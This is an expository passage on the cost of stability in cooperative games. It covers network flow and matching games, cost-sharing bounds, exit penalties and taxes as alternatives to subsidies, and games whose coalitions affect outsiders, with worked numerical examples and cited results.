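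In a threshold flow game, a coalition earns 1 if it can send at least k units and nothing otherwise. For example, if three owners each have one of three parallel cables of capacity 1 and the threshold is 2, any two owners can earn 1, so keeping all three together takes a total payment of 3/2.

The same reasoning works for any network whose cables all have capacity 1. Let F be the maximum flow and k a whole number no greater than F. The smallest stable total is F/k:

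- To show that F/k is enough, pay 1/k to each of the F cables in a minimum cut. A winning coalition sends k units across the cut, so it owns at least k of these cables and receives at least 1.
- To show that less is not enough, split the maximum flow into F routes that share no cables. Any k of these routes can win together, so they need as much as F equal voters with a quota of k, which is F/k.

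This agrees with a theorem in *The Cost of Stability in Network Flow Games* (Resnick, Bachrach and colleagues, 2009). If every cable has capacity b and the threshold is r·b for a whole number r, the cost of stability is F/(r·b). The paper defines the cost of stability as the total payment, so the subsidy is F/(r·b) − 1.

Two separate coalitions can both win exactly when F is at least 2k. In a superadditive game, F is therefore at most 2k − 1, and CoS× is at most 2 − 1/k. The formula F/k requires a threshold that the cables can meet exactly. If three cables of capacity 1 have to carry 1.5 units, F/k is 2, but winning takes two cables, so a total payoff of 3/2 is enough.

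When capacities differ, the same payments to a minimum cut show that F/k is still an upper bound, but it may be higher than necessary. Suppose two cables of capacity 3 run from the source to a relay station, five cables of capacity 1 run from there to the destination, and the threshold is 4. The minimum cut consists of the five small cables, so the bound is 5/4. But no coalition can send 4 units without both large cables, so their owners are veto players, and paying each of them ½ is stable without a subsidy.

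Resnick and colleagues prove that stable payments can be found from any cut of the network. The cables in the cut form a weighted voting game, with their capacities as weights and the threshold as the quota, and payments that are stable in that game are stable in the whole network. They also show that if a network consists of several stretches in a row, its cost of stability equals the lowest cost of stability among the stretches. Suppose the payments add up to less than either of two stretches would need on its own to be stable, and that a share α of them goes to the first stretch. Some coalition that can carry the load across the first stretch then receives less than α, and another that can carry it across the second receives at most 1 − α. Together the two coalitions can win, which is worth 1, but they receive less than 1, so the payments are not stable.

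The exact subsidy is therefore easy to calculate for a long network made of short stretches. In general, however, Resnick and colleagues prove that checking whether given payments are stable is coNP-complete. Even a set of parallel cables with different capacities is a weighted voting game.

Persien, Rey and Rothe (2016) studied the cost of stability in path-disruption games, where players own the junctions of a network and a coalition wins if it can block every route between two points. In the simplest version, where players own every junction between the two points, the total payment needed for stability is d, the number of junctions on the shortest route. Paying the owner of each of these junctions 1 is enough, because every blocking coalition includes at least one of them. No smaller total works, because the owners of the junctions one step from the start can block every route, as can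 the owners of those two steps away, and so on up to d steps. These d winning coalitions do not overlap, so the game is superadditive only if d = 1, in which case it needs no subsidy.

### Players who earn in pairs

Some groups earn their value in pairs, such as a tennis club that enters doubles teams in a tournament. In a matching game, each compatible pair i and j can earn w_ij, each player can be in only one pair, and a coalition earns the most its members can make by pairing up. If players could split their time among partners, their best total would be the solution of

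maximize Σ w_ij x_ij, where the x_ij of each player i add up to at most 1

The dual program minimizes the total payment subject to p_i + p_j ≥ w_ij for every compatible pair. These are exactly the conditions for stability, because a larger coalition earns only what its pairs earn. The smallest stable total therefore equals the value of the best fractional matching. A matching game needs no subsidy exactly when some best fractional matching consists of whole pairs, a test for an empty core that Vazirani (2021), in *The General Graph Matching Game*, credits to Deng and others. Such a matching always exists when each pair needs one player of each of two kinds, such as a buyer and a seller.

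In other matching games, letting players split their time between partners can increase the total value, but no fractions other than halves are needed. We can show this by giving every player a left copy and a right copy, and letting left copies pair only with right copies of compatible partners. Because every pair joins a left copy to a right copy, some matching in whole pairs is at least as good as any fractional one. Averaging over the two copies of each player then gives a best fractional matching for the original game, in which every pair spends all, half or none of its time together. Michel Balinski proved this half-integrality result in 1965.

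The half-time pairs form chains and cycles. In a chain or a cycle with an even number of players, every other pair can work full-time instead without lowering the total. This leaves only cycles with an odd number of players, 2k + 1. If the pairs around such a cycle could earn W in total, they earn W/2 by working half-time. With whole pairs, one player must sit out while the others form k pairs. There are 2k + 1 ways to choose who sits out, and each pair plays in k of them, so the best choice earns at least

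k·W/(2k + 1) = (2k/(2k + 1)) · W/2

The worst case is a triangle, where k is 1 and a matching of whole pairs may earn only two thirds as much as a fractional matching, so CoS× is at most 3/2 in any matching game. A three-player game in which any two players can earn 1 reaches this limit, because only one pair can form at a time. If the shortest odd cycle has five players, the limit falls to 5/4.

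Adding a player can make the subsidy unnecessary. Suppose a fourth player can also earn 1, but only with the first. If those two pair up, the second and third can form another pair. The four then earn 2 in total, and paying each ½ is stable.

CoS× also measures how far payments must fall short of stability when nobody provides a subsidy. Dividing stable payments by CoS× makes them add up to v(N), and every coalition then receives at least 1/CoS× of what it could earn by leaving. In a matching game this is at least two thirds, so no coalition can increase its income by more than half by leaving. Vazirani calls such a division a 2/3-approximate core allocation. He improves it for many players by multiplying payments by 2k/(2k + 1) for players in the half-time odd cycles and paying everyone else in full.

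Xiao, Lu and Fang (2021), in *Approximate Core Allocations for Multiple Partners Matching Games*, let each player make several deals, possibly with the same partner. They guarantee every coalition at least

1 − 1/(ℓ·b)

of what it could earn, where ℓ is the length of the shortest odd cycle and b is the smallest number of deals that any player can make. For three firms that can each make three deals worth 1, this is 8/9. The firms can complete only four deals, since each deal takes one of the nine places from each of two firms, but each pair could complete three. Stability therefore requires 4.5, and CoS× is 9/8.

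However, when players can make several deals each, the integrality gap is only an upper bound on CoS×. Suppose firms A and B can each make two deals, C can make one, and every deal earns 1. The best fractional total is 2.5 and the best whole-number total is 2, a difference of 0.5. No subsidy is necessary, though, because if A and B receive 1 each and C receives nothing, no coalition can do better by leaving. The gap overestimates the subsidy because the dual program assigns a value of ½ to C's only deal, even though A and C together can complete just one deal, which leaves A with unused capacity. Xiao and colleagues report that Biró and others proved that even deciding whether the core is empty is coNP-hard when players can make three deals each.

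An authority that can restrict its members may not need a subsidy. *Capacitated Network Bargaining Games* (2023) shows how to make the group stable by taking away one deal from the player with the lowest dual price in each odd cycle of a suitable fractional solution. That price is at most a third of the cycle's total. In a triangle where each player can make one deal, this bans one player from making deals. The other two then earn 1 and have no reason to leave, but the third player earns nothing.

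### Costs that members share

When members share a cost instead of a profit, a stable arrangement charges no coalition more than it would cost to serve that coalition on its own. Here the best fractional solution costs less than the best whole-number solution, and the subsidy covers the difference.

If the hospitals in the example could buy fractions of machines, they could serve every hospital once by buying half a standard $5 million machine for each of the three pairs, at a cost of 3 × 2.5 = $7.5 million. The cheapest whole purchase is the advanced machine for $9 million, so the integrality gap is 9/7.5 = 1.2. The hospitals can cover at most 1/1.2, or five sixths, of the $9 million, so the subsidy is $1.5 million.

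If the three members split the full $9 million equally, each pair pays $6 million, which is 1.2 times what its own machine would cost. Zou and colleagues prove that if ε is the smallest proportional increase in the costs of all smaller groups that would let the members cover the full bill, then the share they can cover without that increase is 1/(1 + ε).

Bounds for profits do not translate directly into bounds for costs, even if we restate the costs as savings. Bachrach and colleagues show this with two three-player games in which serving any two players costs 10 and serving all three costs 17. In both games, the players can cover 15/17 of the cost. However, CoS× for the savings is 15/13 if serving one player costs 10, and 3/2 if it costs 7.

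A cost game is subadditive if serving two separate groups together never costs more than serving them separately. If the cost also never falls when a group grows, n members can always cover at least 1/(ln n + 1) of the total cost. The proof treats each coalition S as a set that can be bought for its cost c(S), and the task is to buy sets that together include all the members. A fractional solution can buy parts of sets, but for each member, the fractions bought of the sets containing that member must add up to at least 1.

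The dual of this problem looks for the highest total charge for which no coalition pays more than c(S), which is exactly the payer's problem. The share of the cost that members can cover is therefore 1 divided by the integrality gap. The following greedy method limits that gap:

1. Buy the set with the lowest price per member not yet served, and charge each newly served member that price. Repeat until everyone is served. The charges add up to at least the cost of serving all n members together.
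2. Consider any coalition S with s members. When j of them are still unserved, the payer could buy S at a price of c(S)/j for each of these members. The next member of S to be served therefore pays at most c(S)/j.
3. Adding these limits for j from s down to 1 shows that S pays at most c(S)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s).

Let H_n be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If the payer divides all charges by H_n, no coalition pays more than the cost of serving it separately, and the members together cover at least 1/H_n of the total cost. Because H_n is at most ln n + 1, this proves the bound. For 100 members, H_n is about 5.19, so they can always cover at least 19% of the cost.

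The members may really be able to cover only a small share. Suppose seven towns need water, and a plant costs $10 million and can serve any four towns that remain after removing one line of the Fano plane. Any two lines share a town, which neither of the corresponding plants can serve, so the towns need three plants for $30 million. Each of the seven groups of four could build its own plant, so none of them will pay more than $10 million. Each town belongs to four of these groups, so

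4 · p(N) ≤ 7 · 10

The towns therefore pay at most $17.5 million, or 58% of the cost, and someone else must pay $12.5 million.

Larger versions have a lower recovery rate. Suppose there are 2^k − 1 towns, each labelled with a different string of k zeros and ones that contains at least one 1, and the possible plants have the same labels. A plant can serve a town if the number of positions where both labels have a 1 is odd. Serving every town then takes k plants, but the towns will pay for fewer than two. With 1,023 towns, they need ten plants and cover less than 20% of the cost. Other known examples come even closer to the general bound, so no guarantee substantially better than 1/ln n is possible for large groups.

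The guarantee is much better if members are interchangeable. Bachrach and colleagues prove that such members can always cover at least n/(2(n − 1)) of a subadditive cost, which is more than half. The hospitals would cover exactly this minimum share if the advanced machine were not for sale. They would then need two standard machines for $10 million, but could still pay only $7.5 million, or three quarters of the cost.

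### When users can hide what a service is worth to them

These limits assume that the payer knows whom to serve. If users can decline the service, they may understate its value to obtain a lower charge. A strategyproof method prevents any user from gaining this way, and a group-strategyproof method also protects against users who misreport together. Cross-monotonic charges, where no user's charge rises when more users join, can provide this stronger protection.

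For the hospitals, this protection adds nothing to the $1.5 million shortfall that stability alone causes. The payer can charge $5 million to a hospital that buys alone and $2.5 million each if two or three take part. No hospital's charge rises when another joins, and all three together still pay $7.5 million.

Requiring strategyproofness does not lower the general cost-recovery guarantee for set cover. Devanur, Mihail and Vazirani give a strategyproof method that recovers 1/(ln n + 1) of the cost, and Bachrach and colleagues point out that no better guarantee is possible even if only stability is required.

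In facility location, however, protecting against misreporting greatly reduces the share of the cost that charges are guaranteed to recover. Users share the cost of opening facilities and connecting each user to one, and connection costs behave like distances. Goemans and Skutella showed that an integrality gap again determines the share that stable charges can recover. Shi Li's 2011 algorithm implies that this gap is at most 1.488, so stable charges can always recover at least 67% of the cost. Examples with a gap of about 1.463 limit any such guarantee to about 68%. The strategyproof method of Devanur and others guarantees only 46.2%. Pál and Tardos recover a third with cross-monotonic charges, and Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni proved that no cross-monotonic method can guarantee more.

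For Steiner trees, it is less clear how much of the loss is due to stability. Suppose a source has links to three relay stations, each relay has links to a different pair of three users, and every link costs 1. Connecting two users costs 3, since they can share a relay, but connecting all three costs 5. No pair will pay more than 3, so the three users together pay at most 4.5, or 90% of the cost.

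Könemann and others extend Jain and Vazirani's group-strategyproof guarantee of recovering half the cost to Steiner forests, where different groups of users need separate connections. They suggest that no group-strategyproof method can guarantee more. Bachrach and colleagues leave open whether a method that only has to be stable could guarantee more than half for Steiner trees.

| Shared cost | Share recoverable with stable charges | Share recovered with protection against misreporting |
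|---|---|---|
| Any subadditive cost that never falls as the group grows | At least 1/(ln n + 1) | 1/(ln n + 1) |
| Facility location | At least 67% | 46.2% for single users, 33% for groups |
| Steiner tree | At least 50%, exact limit unknown | 50% |
| Spanning tree, with no relay sites | 100% | 100% |

A payer has no reason to accept the lower recovery rates in the last column if they already know that every member needs the service, as the mayor knows every hospital does.

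## Exit penalties and taxes in place of a subsidy

Instead of paying part of the hospitals' bill, the mayor could make it more expensive to leave the group, for example by charging a fee to any pair that buys its own machine. A pair pays $6 million under an equal split and $5 million for its own machine, so a fee of $1 million would be enough, and nobody would pay it if the threat works.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced two versions of this idea in 1966. In the strong version, a departing coalition pays a single charge, whatever its size. In the weak version, it pays a charge for each of its members. The smallest sufficient charges are

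ε_S = the smallest ε ≥ 0 for which some division p of v(N) gives p(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S

ε_W = the smallest ε ≥ 0 for which some division p of v(N) gives p(S) ≥ v(S) − ε·|S| for every coalition S

The divisions that become stable at a charge of ε_S form the least core, which game theorists often use to choose a division when the core is empty. This section uses ε_S and ε_W only to measure how much a coalition must be charged for leaving.

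An equal split gives each pair of developers 66⅔, which is 13⅓ less than the 80 it could earn by itself. To keep a pair from leaving, the exit penalty must therefore be at least 13⅓, or 6⅔ per member. No other division allows a lower penalty, because some pair always receives 66⅔ or less.

### A charge for each departing member

The three developers need a subsidy of 20, which is three times the charge per member. The same relation holds in every game:

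CoS+ = n·ε_W

Bachrach and colleagues credit this result to Bejan and Gómez, and Zou and colleagues give a short proof by substitution. Suppose a division p of v(N) is stable when each departing member pays ε. If every player instead receives ε more and leaving is free, each coalition S gains ε·|S|, which is what it would have paid to leave. The new payments are stable and total v(N) + nε, so CoS+ is at most n·ε_W.

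Suppose stable payments total v(N) + CoS+, and each player gives up CoS+/n. The remaining payments total v(N), and each coalition S still receives at least v(S) − |S|·CoS+/n. An exit charge of CoS+/n per member is therefore enough to keep every coalition from leaving, so ε_W is at most CoS+/n.

Every bound on the subsidy is thus also a bound on this charge. In a superadditive game with 100 players, a subsidy of nine times the joint value is always enough, so the charge per member never has to exceed 9% of that value.

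However, the equation holds in general only if a member can end up with less than nothing. Suppose a fourth developer joins the three and adds nothing to any coalition. The subsidy is still 20, so ε_W falls to 5. The original developers then receive 35 each, and the newcomer pays 5 to the others. The newcomer accepts this because leaving would also cost 5. If no member can be made to pay in, the charge must return to 6⅔. For monotone games with this restriction, Bachrach and colleagues prove that the smallest charge per member lies between CoS+/n and CoS+/2.

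### One charge for the whole group

With a single charge per coalition, the exact relation to the subsidy depends on the game. For superadditive games,

n/(n − 1) · ε_S ≤ CoS+ ≤ √n · ε_S

The lower bound holds even without superadditivity. A departing coalition has at most n − 1 members, so a charge of ε_W per member never costs it more than (n − 1)·ε_W. A single charge of that amount deters every coalition at least as well. Therefore ε_S is at most (n − 1)·ε_W, which equals (n − 1)/n times CoS+. (The summary table in Bachrach and colleagues' article misprints the factor in the lower bound as (n − 1)/n.)

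A game reaches this bound if any n − 1 players can earn the whole value of 1, because its subsidy is then 1/(n − 1) and its charge is 1/n. The three developers also reach it, since their subsidy of 20 is 3/2 of their charge of 13⅓.

The bound can also show that a proposed fine is higher than necessary. *Stable solutions of grand coalitions in unbalanced cooperative games*, a survey by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), describes four users who share facilities that cost 29 in total. The users can be charged at most 26.5 in total before some group prefers to leave, so they need a subsidy of 2.5. The survey proposes a fine of 2 per departing group as an alternative. With four users, however, the fine never has to exceed ¾ of the subsidy, so 1.875 would be enough.

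For the upper bound, take a division p of v(N) that is stable when leaving costs ε_S. Multiply each coalition's condition by its weight in a balanced collection that determines CoS+, and let W be the sum of the weights. Adding the conditions gives

v(N) = Σ δ_S p(S) ≥ Σ δ_S v(S) − W·ε_S = v(N) + CoS+ − W·ε_S

so CoS+ is at most W·ε_S. In a superadditive game, some such collection consists of coalitions that all overlap, and W is then at most √n.

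Projective planes come close to this bound. The seven firms of the Fano plane, which earn 90 together, need a subsidy of 120. An equal split gives each triple 38.6, so the charge for leaving must be 51.4 per triple. The subsidy is therefore 7/3, or about 2.33, times the charge, compared with the bound of √7, or about 2.65.

In a simple game, the subsidy is exactly CoS× times the charge. If m is the largest share of the prize that some division guarantees to every winning coalition, leaving must cost 1 − m, and raising the guaranteed share to 1 takes a total of 1/m. It follows that

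ε_S = 1 − 1/CoS×

The charge therefore stays below the value of the prize even when the subsidy is many times that value. In the projective plane with 57 players, the subsidy is 6.125 times the prize, while the charge is 86% of the prize.

### Using a penalty and a subsidy together

*Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation* (Liu, Qi and Xu, 2018) combines a penalty with a subsidy, for cases where the authority cannot impose the full penalty and the payer cannot afford the full subsidy. The authority charges a penalty z to any coalition that leaves, and the payer subsidizes the players if all of them stay. The penalty-subsidy function, ω(z), gives the smallest subsidy that keeps the grand coalition together at each z.

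For the three developers, a penalty of z reduces what each pair could earn on its own to 80 − z. The required total falls to 3(80 − z)/2, so

ω(z) = 20 − 1.5z, for z up to 13⅓

If the authority can collect at most 8 from a departing pair, for example, the payer must add 8. Qi's *Cooperative Game Models for Scheduling Problems* gives a cost-sharing example with the same slope. Any two players can do their jobs for 14, and all three can for 22. With a penalty of z, the group needs a subsidy of 1 − 1.5z, which reaches zero at z = ⅔.

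Other games can have curves with several straight pieces, and each piece is flatter than the one before. To see why, apply the formula with balanced weights to the reduced values v(S) − z. As long as a subsidy is still necessary,

ω(z) = max [Σ δ_S v(S) − z·Σ δ_S] − v(N)

where the weights are positive only on coalitions smaller than N. For any fixed weights, the expression is a straight line in z that falls by Σ δ_S for each unit of penalty. Only the minimal balanced collections matter, and there are finitely many of them. The highest of finitely many straight lines is always convex and piecewise linear.

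In a superadditive game, each unit of penalty reduces the subsidy needed by between n/(n − 1) and √n units, for the same reasons that give the bounds on CoS+. With three players, only the three pairs can make a subsidy necessary, so the graph of subsidy against penalty is a straight line and always has a slope of −1.5.

With five firms, the subsidy can fall more slowly as the penalty rises. Suppose any three can earn 72, any four can earn 95, all five earn 100, and smaller groups earn nothing. Without a penalty, groups of three require 24 per firm, so the subsidy is 20. A penalty of 3 lowers this requirement to 23 per firm and the subsidy to 15. Groups of four then also require 23 per firm, and at higher penalties they require more than groups of three. The first 3 units of penalty therefore reduce the subsidy by 5, but the next 3 reduce it by only 3.75. Each group that leaves pays the penalty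 once, so firms in a larger group each pay less, and larger groups determine the subsidy as the penalty rises.

Qi's scheduling game has a curve with three pieces. Each of four players has a job, and each coalition processes its jobs on one machine at a cost that depends on how long the jobs take to finish. The jobs cost 20, 18, 14 and 8 if each has its own machine, and 115 if all four share one. Qi finds that the players need either a subsidy of 55 or a penalty of 19.5. The costs of the other coalitions determine the curve between these points:

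| Penalty per coalition | Groups that determine the subsidy | Smallest subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | each player alone | 55 − 4z |
| 5 to 11 | players 1 and 4 together, 2 and 3 alone | 50 − 3z |
| 11 to 19.5 | players 1 and 3 together, 2 and 4 together | 39 − 2z |

In each row, one unit of penalty reduces the subsidy needed by one unit per group, since each group would pay the penalty separately.

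Convexity also makes such a curve easier to compute. The first and last lines in the table meet at a penalty of 8 and a subsidy of 23. Solving the linear program at that penalty gives a subsidy of 26, so another piece must lie between them. That piece is 50 − 3z, and checking the points where it meets the other two lines completes the curve.

Liu, Qi and Xu designed two algorithms that construct the curve, or an approximation of it, by solving for the subsidy at chosen penalties. When even one such calculation is too slow, an approximate answer may be necessary. *Lagrangian heuristic for simultaneous subsidization and penalization* gives a method for finding pairs of subsidies and penalties that keep the grand coalition together, and applies it to travelling salesperson games.

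### When the members fund the payment themselves

A levy on the three developers can replace the outside payment if those who leave must also pay it. Suppose an authority collects 6⅔ from each developer, whether or not they stay, and returns the 20 to the group only if all three stay. Together they still have 100 to divide. A pair that leaves earns 80 and pays 13⅓ in tax, so it keeps 66⅔, the same as it would receive from an equal split of the 100.

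The tax can differ between players, and it can stabilize the group exactly when it raises at least CoS+, provided that members can end up with negative amounts. Let t_i be the tax on player i, and take any stable payments that total v(N) + CoS+. If the taxes add up to CoS+, subtracting each player's tax from that player's payment leaves a division of v(N). A coalition that leaves has the same taxes deducted from its earnings, so it still has no reason to leave. A smaller total would not be enough, because adding the taxes back would give stable payments that total less than v(N) + CoS+, which is the minimum.

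Who pays the tax affects how much each developer keeps. When the taxes total 20, each developer ends up with 40 minus their own tax. If A pays nothing, B pays 5 and C pays 15, the only stable division of the 100 is 40, 35 and 25.

Bejan and Gómez's 2009 paper uses such individual amounts to define the extended core, which contains the divisions of v(N) that need the smallest total top-up to become stable. For the developers, these are the divisions that give nobody more than 40. The extended core excludes a division of 50, 30 and 20 because it needs a top-up of 30.

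Zick, Polukarov and Jennings extended the taxation approach in 2013. As Zou and colleagues describe it, their version sets an amount for each coalition instead of each player, which requires many more amounts but allows more flexibility. Suppose A and B could earn 90, A and C 80, and B and C 60, while all three together earn 100. A uniform charge would have to be 10 per pair. If charges can differ, charging only the pair A and B 30 is also enough, and giving A 40, B 20 and C 40 is then stable.

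A tax can also fall on something the members use. In another of Qi's examples, four players have jobs that take 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of time. They pay the sum of their jobs' completion times, plus 9.5 for each machine they use. Together they use two machines at a cost of 38, but stable charges cover only 37.25. A tax of 0.5 per machine raises the price of a machine to 10, the players' bill to 39 and the stable charges to 38. The tax on the two machines brings in 1, which covers the remaining gap. It works because a group that left would pay the higher price too.

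These schemes bring in no outside money, so they are not subsidies in the original sense. A subsidy of 20 gives the developers 120 to share, whereas a tax and refund leaves them with 100, which they accept only because the tax has made their alternatives worse.

If members pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it by leaving, the authority does not have to pursue them for the money later. But a pair that could earn 80 by itself would refuse to pay a deposit in order to receive 66⅔. So the authority must be able to make the deposit compulsory, or the members must have committed before the pair had this alternative.

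### Money or authority

The following table compares the tools for the three developers when they share equally.

| Tool | Amount | Each developer receives | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 20 | 40 | an outside payer with money |
| Penalty per coalition | 13⅓ | 33⅓ | power to charge those who leave |
| Penalty per member | 6⅔ | 33⅓ | power to charge those who leave |
| Tax with refund | 6⅔ each | 33⅓ | power to tax members whether or not they stay |

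Unlike a subsidy, which must be paid whenever it works, a penalty that works requires no payout from the authority, but it must be credible. If a pair cares only about its average income and expects only an even chance of having to pay, the authority must threaten 26⅔ instead of 13⅓. A court or regulator may be able to enforce such a penalty on firms in the same country, but rival states considering a joint AI project have no comparable authority over them.

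A penalty can also hold together a group that should split up. The five plumbers, who earn 100 a day as a team and 100 each on their own, would stay if leaving cost 80. They would then bear the loss of 400 a day themselves, whereas a subsidy would shift it to the payer. Likewise, the players in Qi's scheduling game would pay a total of 115 to share a machine, although separate machines would cost only 60.

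Liu (2015), in *To stabilize grand coalitions in unbalanced cooperative games*, similarly distinguishes a subsidy, which uses up the third party's resources, from a penalty, which causes dissatisfaction among the players. One reason to combine them is that some outside money can reduce the penalty players face. Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest that a ride-sharing platform could use both by subsidizing some passengers and fining drivers who cancel an order.

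An authority that controls the members' alternatives may not need either tool. In the facility example, preventing one facility from serving one user makes the group of four stable without changing its total cost of 29. Liu's thesis studies how to achieve this with the fewest restrictions, such as toll stations on certain routes. *Stabilizing Grand Cooperation via Cost Adjustment* instead changes existing cost coefficients, so no coalition faces a special charge for leaving. The new costs must make the desired form of cooperation the cheapest for the whole group and keep its total bill within a set range.

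## When leaving changes the value of those who stay

The bounds on the cost of stability assume that a coalition earns the same amount whatever the other players do, which is not true of many groups. A firm that leaves a cartel earns more if the remaining firms keep prices high together than if they all start competing. In the best-known application, climate treaties, a country outside the treaty still benefits when members cut their emissions.

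Thrall and Lucas introduced a model for such cases in 1963. In a partition function game, the value of a coalition S depends on how all the players are grouped, so it is written v(S; P), where P is a partition that contains S. Externalities are positive if S gains when other coalitions merge, and negative if it loses.

For example, three players could produce something that also benefits people who do not help to pay for it:

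| Who works together | Earnings |
|---|---|
| All three | 100 |
| A pair | 50 for the pair, 45 for the outsider |
| Nobody | 15 each |

The externality is positive, because a player outside earns 45 if the other two work together and only 15 if they do not.

### What a departing group expects of the others

Whether a coalition gains by leaving now depends on how it expects the others to respond. Three assumptions are common, and each has its own version of the core:

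- **The others break up.** Each remaining player acts alone. The divisions of v(N) that no coalition would then reject form the γ-core.
- **The others stay together.** They form a single coalition, and the stable divisions form the δ-core.
- **The others do their worst.** They act to make the departing coalition's payoff as low as possible, which gives the α-core and the β-core.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, trace the third assumption to Aumann in 1959 and the other two to Hart and Kurz in 1983. However, Chander (2015) points out in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* that Hart and Kurz considered only what happens when one member leaves one coalition. He credits the current definition of the γ-core to his own 1997 paper with Tulkens, and the δ-core to Maskin in 2003.

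In the α-core, the departing coalition chooses its actions first and the others then respond in the most harmful way, while in the β-core the others choose first. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, proves that a coalition's expected value never falls from the α version to the β version, or from the β version to the γ version. The smallest sufficient subsidy therefore follows the same order.

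Chander considers the α-core and β-core too large. For instance, if each of two competing firms can drive the other's profit to zero, every division of their maximum joint profit is stable, however little one of them receives. But a firm may also ruin itself by doing this, so the threat may not be credible.

### A subsidy of 0 or 35

In the example, a player who leaves alone and thinks the other two will break up expects to earn 15. An equal split gives each player 33⅓ and each pair 66⅔, while a pair could earn only 50 by leaving. Nobody has a reason to leave, so no subsidy is needed.

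If a lone leaver instead expects the other two to stay together, each player must receive at least 45. Stability then requires 135 in total, and the three earn only 100 together, so the subsidy is 35. A single departure would lower total earnings only to 95, so the payer would spend 35 to prevent a loss of 5.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos allow for expectations between these two by letting a departing coalition assign a probability to each way the others might group themselves. If a lone leaver thinks the other two will stay together with probability q, it expects 15 + 30q, and

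CoS+ = max{0, 90q − 55}

No subsidy is needed until q exceeds 11/18, or about 61%. For larger groups of interchangeable players with positive externalities, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos give conditions under which an equal split remains stable. Roughly, as the number of players grows, potential leavers must think it less likely that the others will form large coalitions, perhaps because coordination becomes harder.

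The more reasonable expectation depends on what the two remaining players would want to do. They earn 50 together and 30 apart, so they would probably stay together. One approach, due to Huang and Sjöström and to Kóczy, first works out the outcome of the game among the remaining players, then uses it to determine what a leaver can expect. Here the leaver would expect 45, so the subsidy would be 35.

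Chander reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that negotiations restart whenever all players are on their own. If the remaining two work together, they earn 25 each from then on. If they refuse, they earn 15 each for one round, but the leaver also gets only 15 and has a reason to return. If all three then agree to split 100 equally, each gets 33⅓ in every later round. By refusing, each of the two loses 10 once and gains 8⅓ per round afterwards, so they refuse if they are patient enough, and no one can count on earning 45 by leaving.

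This argument depends on the rule that any coalition smaller than N is permanent once it forms. If the remaining two could work together while waiting for the leaver to come back, they would have no reason to accept 15, and the leaver would have no reason to hurry.

Maskin's example has the same structure. Three players earn 24 together, and the three possible pairs earn 12, 13 and 14. A player outside a pair earns 9, but each player earns 0 if all three are apart. No subsidy is needed if the other two would split up after a player leaves, but a subsidy of 3 is needed if they would stay together. In Maskin's model, the players bargain one after another and can commit to staying out. The first player stays out and earns 9, while the other two form a pair and earn 14, so total earnings are 23 instead of 24.

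The choice of assumption also matters in other settings. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) shows that in one game among firms, the γ-core is never empty, but the δ-core is empty if there are enough firms. Kóczy reports that in Funaki and Yamato's model of a shared resource, players with pessimistic expectations can avoid overusing the resource, but four or more players with optimistic expectations cannot.

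A payer who finds a subsidy of 35 too expensive could settle for partial cooperation. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) propose a way of sharing gains that stabilizes whichever potentially stable coalition produces the highest total earnings. In the example, this would be a pair. Its members earn 25 each and would earn 15 each if they separated. Total earnings with the pair are 95, without any subsidy.

### When one group's success harms the others

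In a race, such as one between AI developers, externalities are negative. Suppose three firms earn 100 together and 25 each apart. If a pair has no effect on the outsider, the pair earns 60 and the outsider still earns 25. Now let the pair also take business from the outsider:

| Taken from the outsider | Pair earns | Outsider earns | Smallest subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 15 | 5 |
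| 20 | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 85 | 0 | 27.5 |

The pair and the outsider always earn 85 in total, so the race only changes how they split it. A firm that leaves alone and faces a united pair can expect less and less, while every pair can demand more. The subsidy is the same whether the remaining firms would break up or stay together, because a departing pair leaves only one firm behind, and a single firm could earn too little alone to affect the subsidy.

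The assumption matters again when one firm is strong. In an example from Chander, three players earn 15 together. Apart, the first two earn 2 each and the third earns 9. If any two form a pair, the pair earns 9 and the outsider earns 1. If the third player expects the others to separate when it leaves, it demands 9, and the first two demand another 9 as a pair. These demands total 18, so the subsidy is 3. If the third player expects the others to unite, it can hope for only 1 by leaving, and a split of 5 each is stable without a subsidy. In a race, a player that leaves does better if the others separate, which is the reverse of the case with positive externalities.

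Negative externalities can also make the grand coalition inefficient even when no merger of two coalitions lowers their combined earnings. Suppose three separate firms earn 40 each. If two merge, they still earn 80 together, but the third firm earns nothing. If the third then joins them, the total stays at 80, which is 40 less than the three firms would earn apart. *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities* (Hafalir, 2007) shows that a natural extension of superadditivity, which this example satisfies, does not guarantee that the grand coalition is efficient. It gives a stronger condition, similar to convexity, that guarantees both efficiency and a nonempty core.

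### How much of the √n bound survives

In 2018, Bachrach and colleagues suggested extending the cost of stability to partition function games in future work. We know of no later paper that defines or bounds it for these games. Still, part of the existing theory applies once we fix an assumption about outsiders. Each coalition S then has a single expected value w(S), with w(N) = v(N), and these values form an ordinary game. Chander uses such games to apply the Bondareva–Shapley theorem to the γ-core and δ-core.

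The linear program and the closed formula for CoS× therefore still hold, and the subsidy still equals n times the smallest exit charge per member. In the first example, a subsidy of 35 corresponds to a charge of 11⅔ on each player who leaves.

Externalities also do not affect the √n proof's argument that balanced weights on pairwise intersecting coalitions add up to at most √n, because it involves only sets and weights. The proof also needs every w(S) to be at most v(N), which holds if no coalition's value is negative and no partition has a greater total value than the grand coalition.

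The step that can fail moves weight from two disjoint coalitions S and T to their union, which requires w(S ∪ T) ≥ w(S) + w(T). In the first example, if the others are expected to stay together, two players expect 45 each from leaving separately but only 50 in total from leaving as a pair. Their separate expectations cannot both be right, because each assumes the other player stays.

Without this step, the subsidy can exceed the bound. Suppose the example is changed so that when two players form a pair, the pair earns 20 and the outsider earns 75, and when all three separate, each earns 10. If each player expects the other two to stay together, stability requires 225, which is 2.25 times the joint value and above the bound of √3, or about 1.73. Paying every player v(N) is still enough, so the ratio is at most n, but it can come as close to n as we like in similar games with larger groups.

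The bound can also fail in a race. Suppose six firms compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the largest team of two or more, and tied teams share it equally. If all six work alone, nobody wins. The required total depends on what leavers expect:

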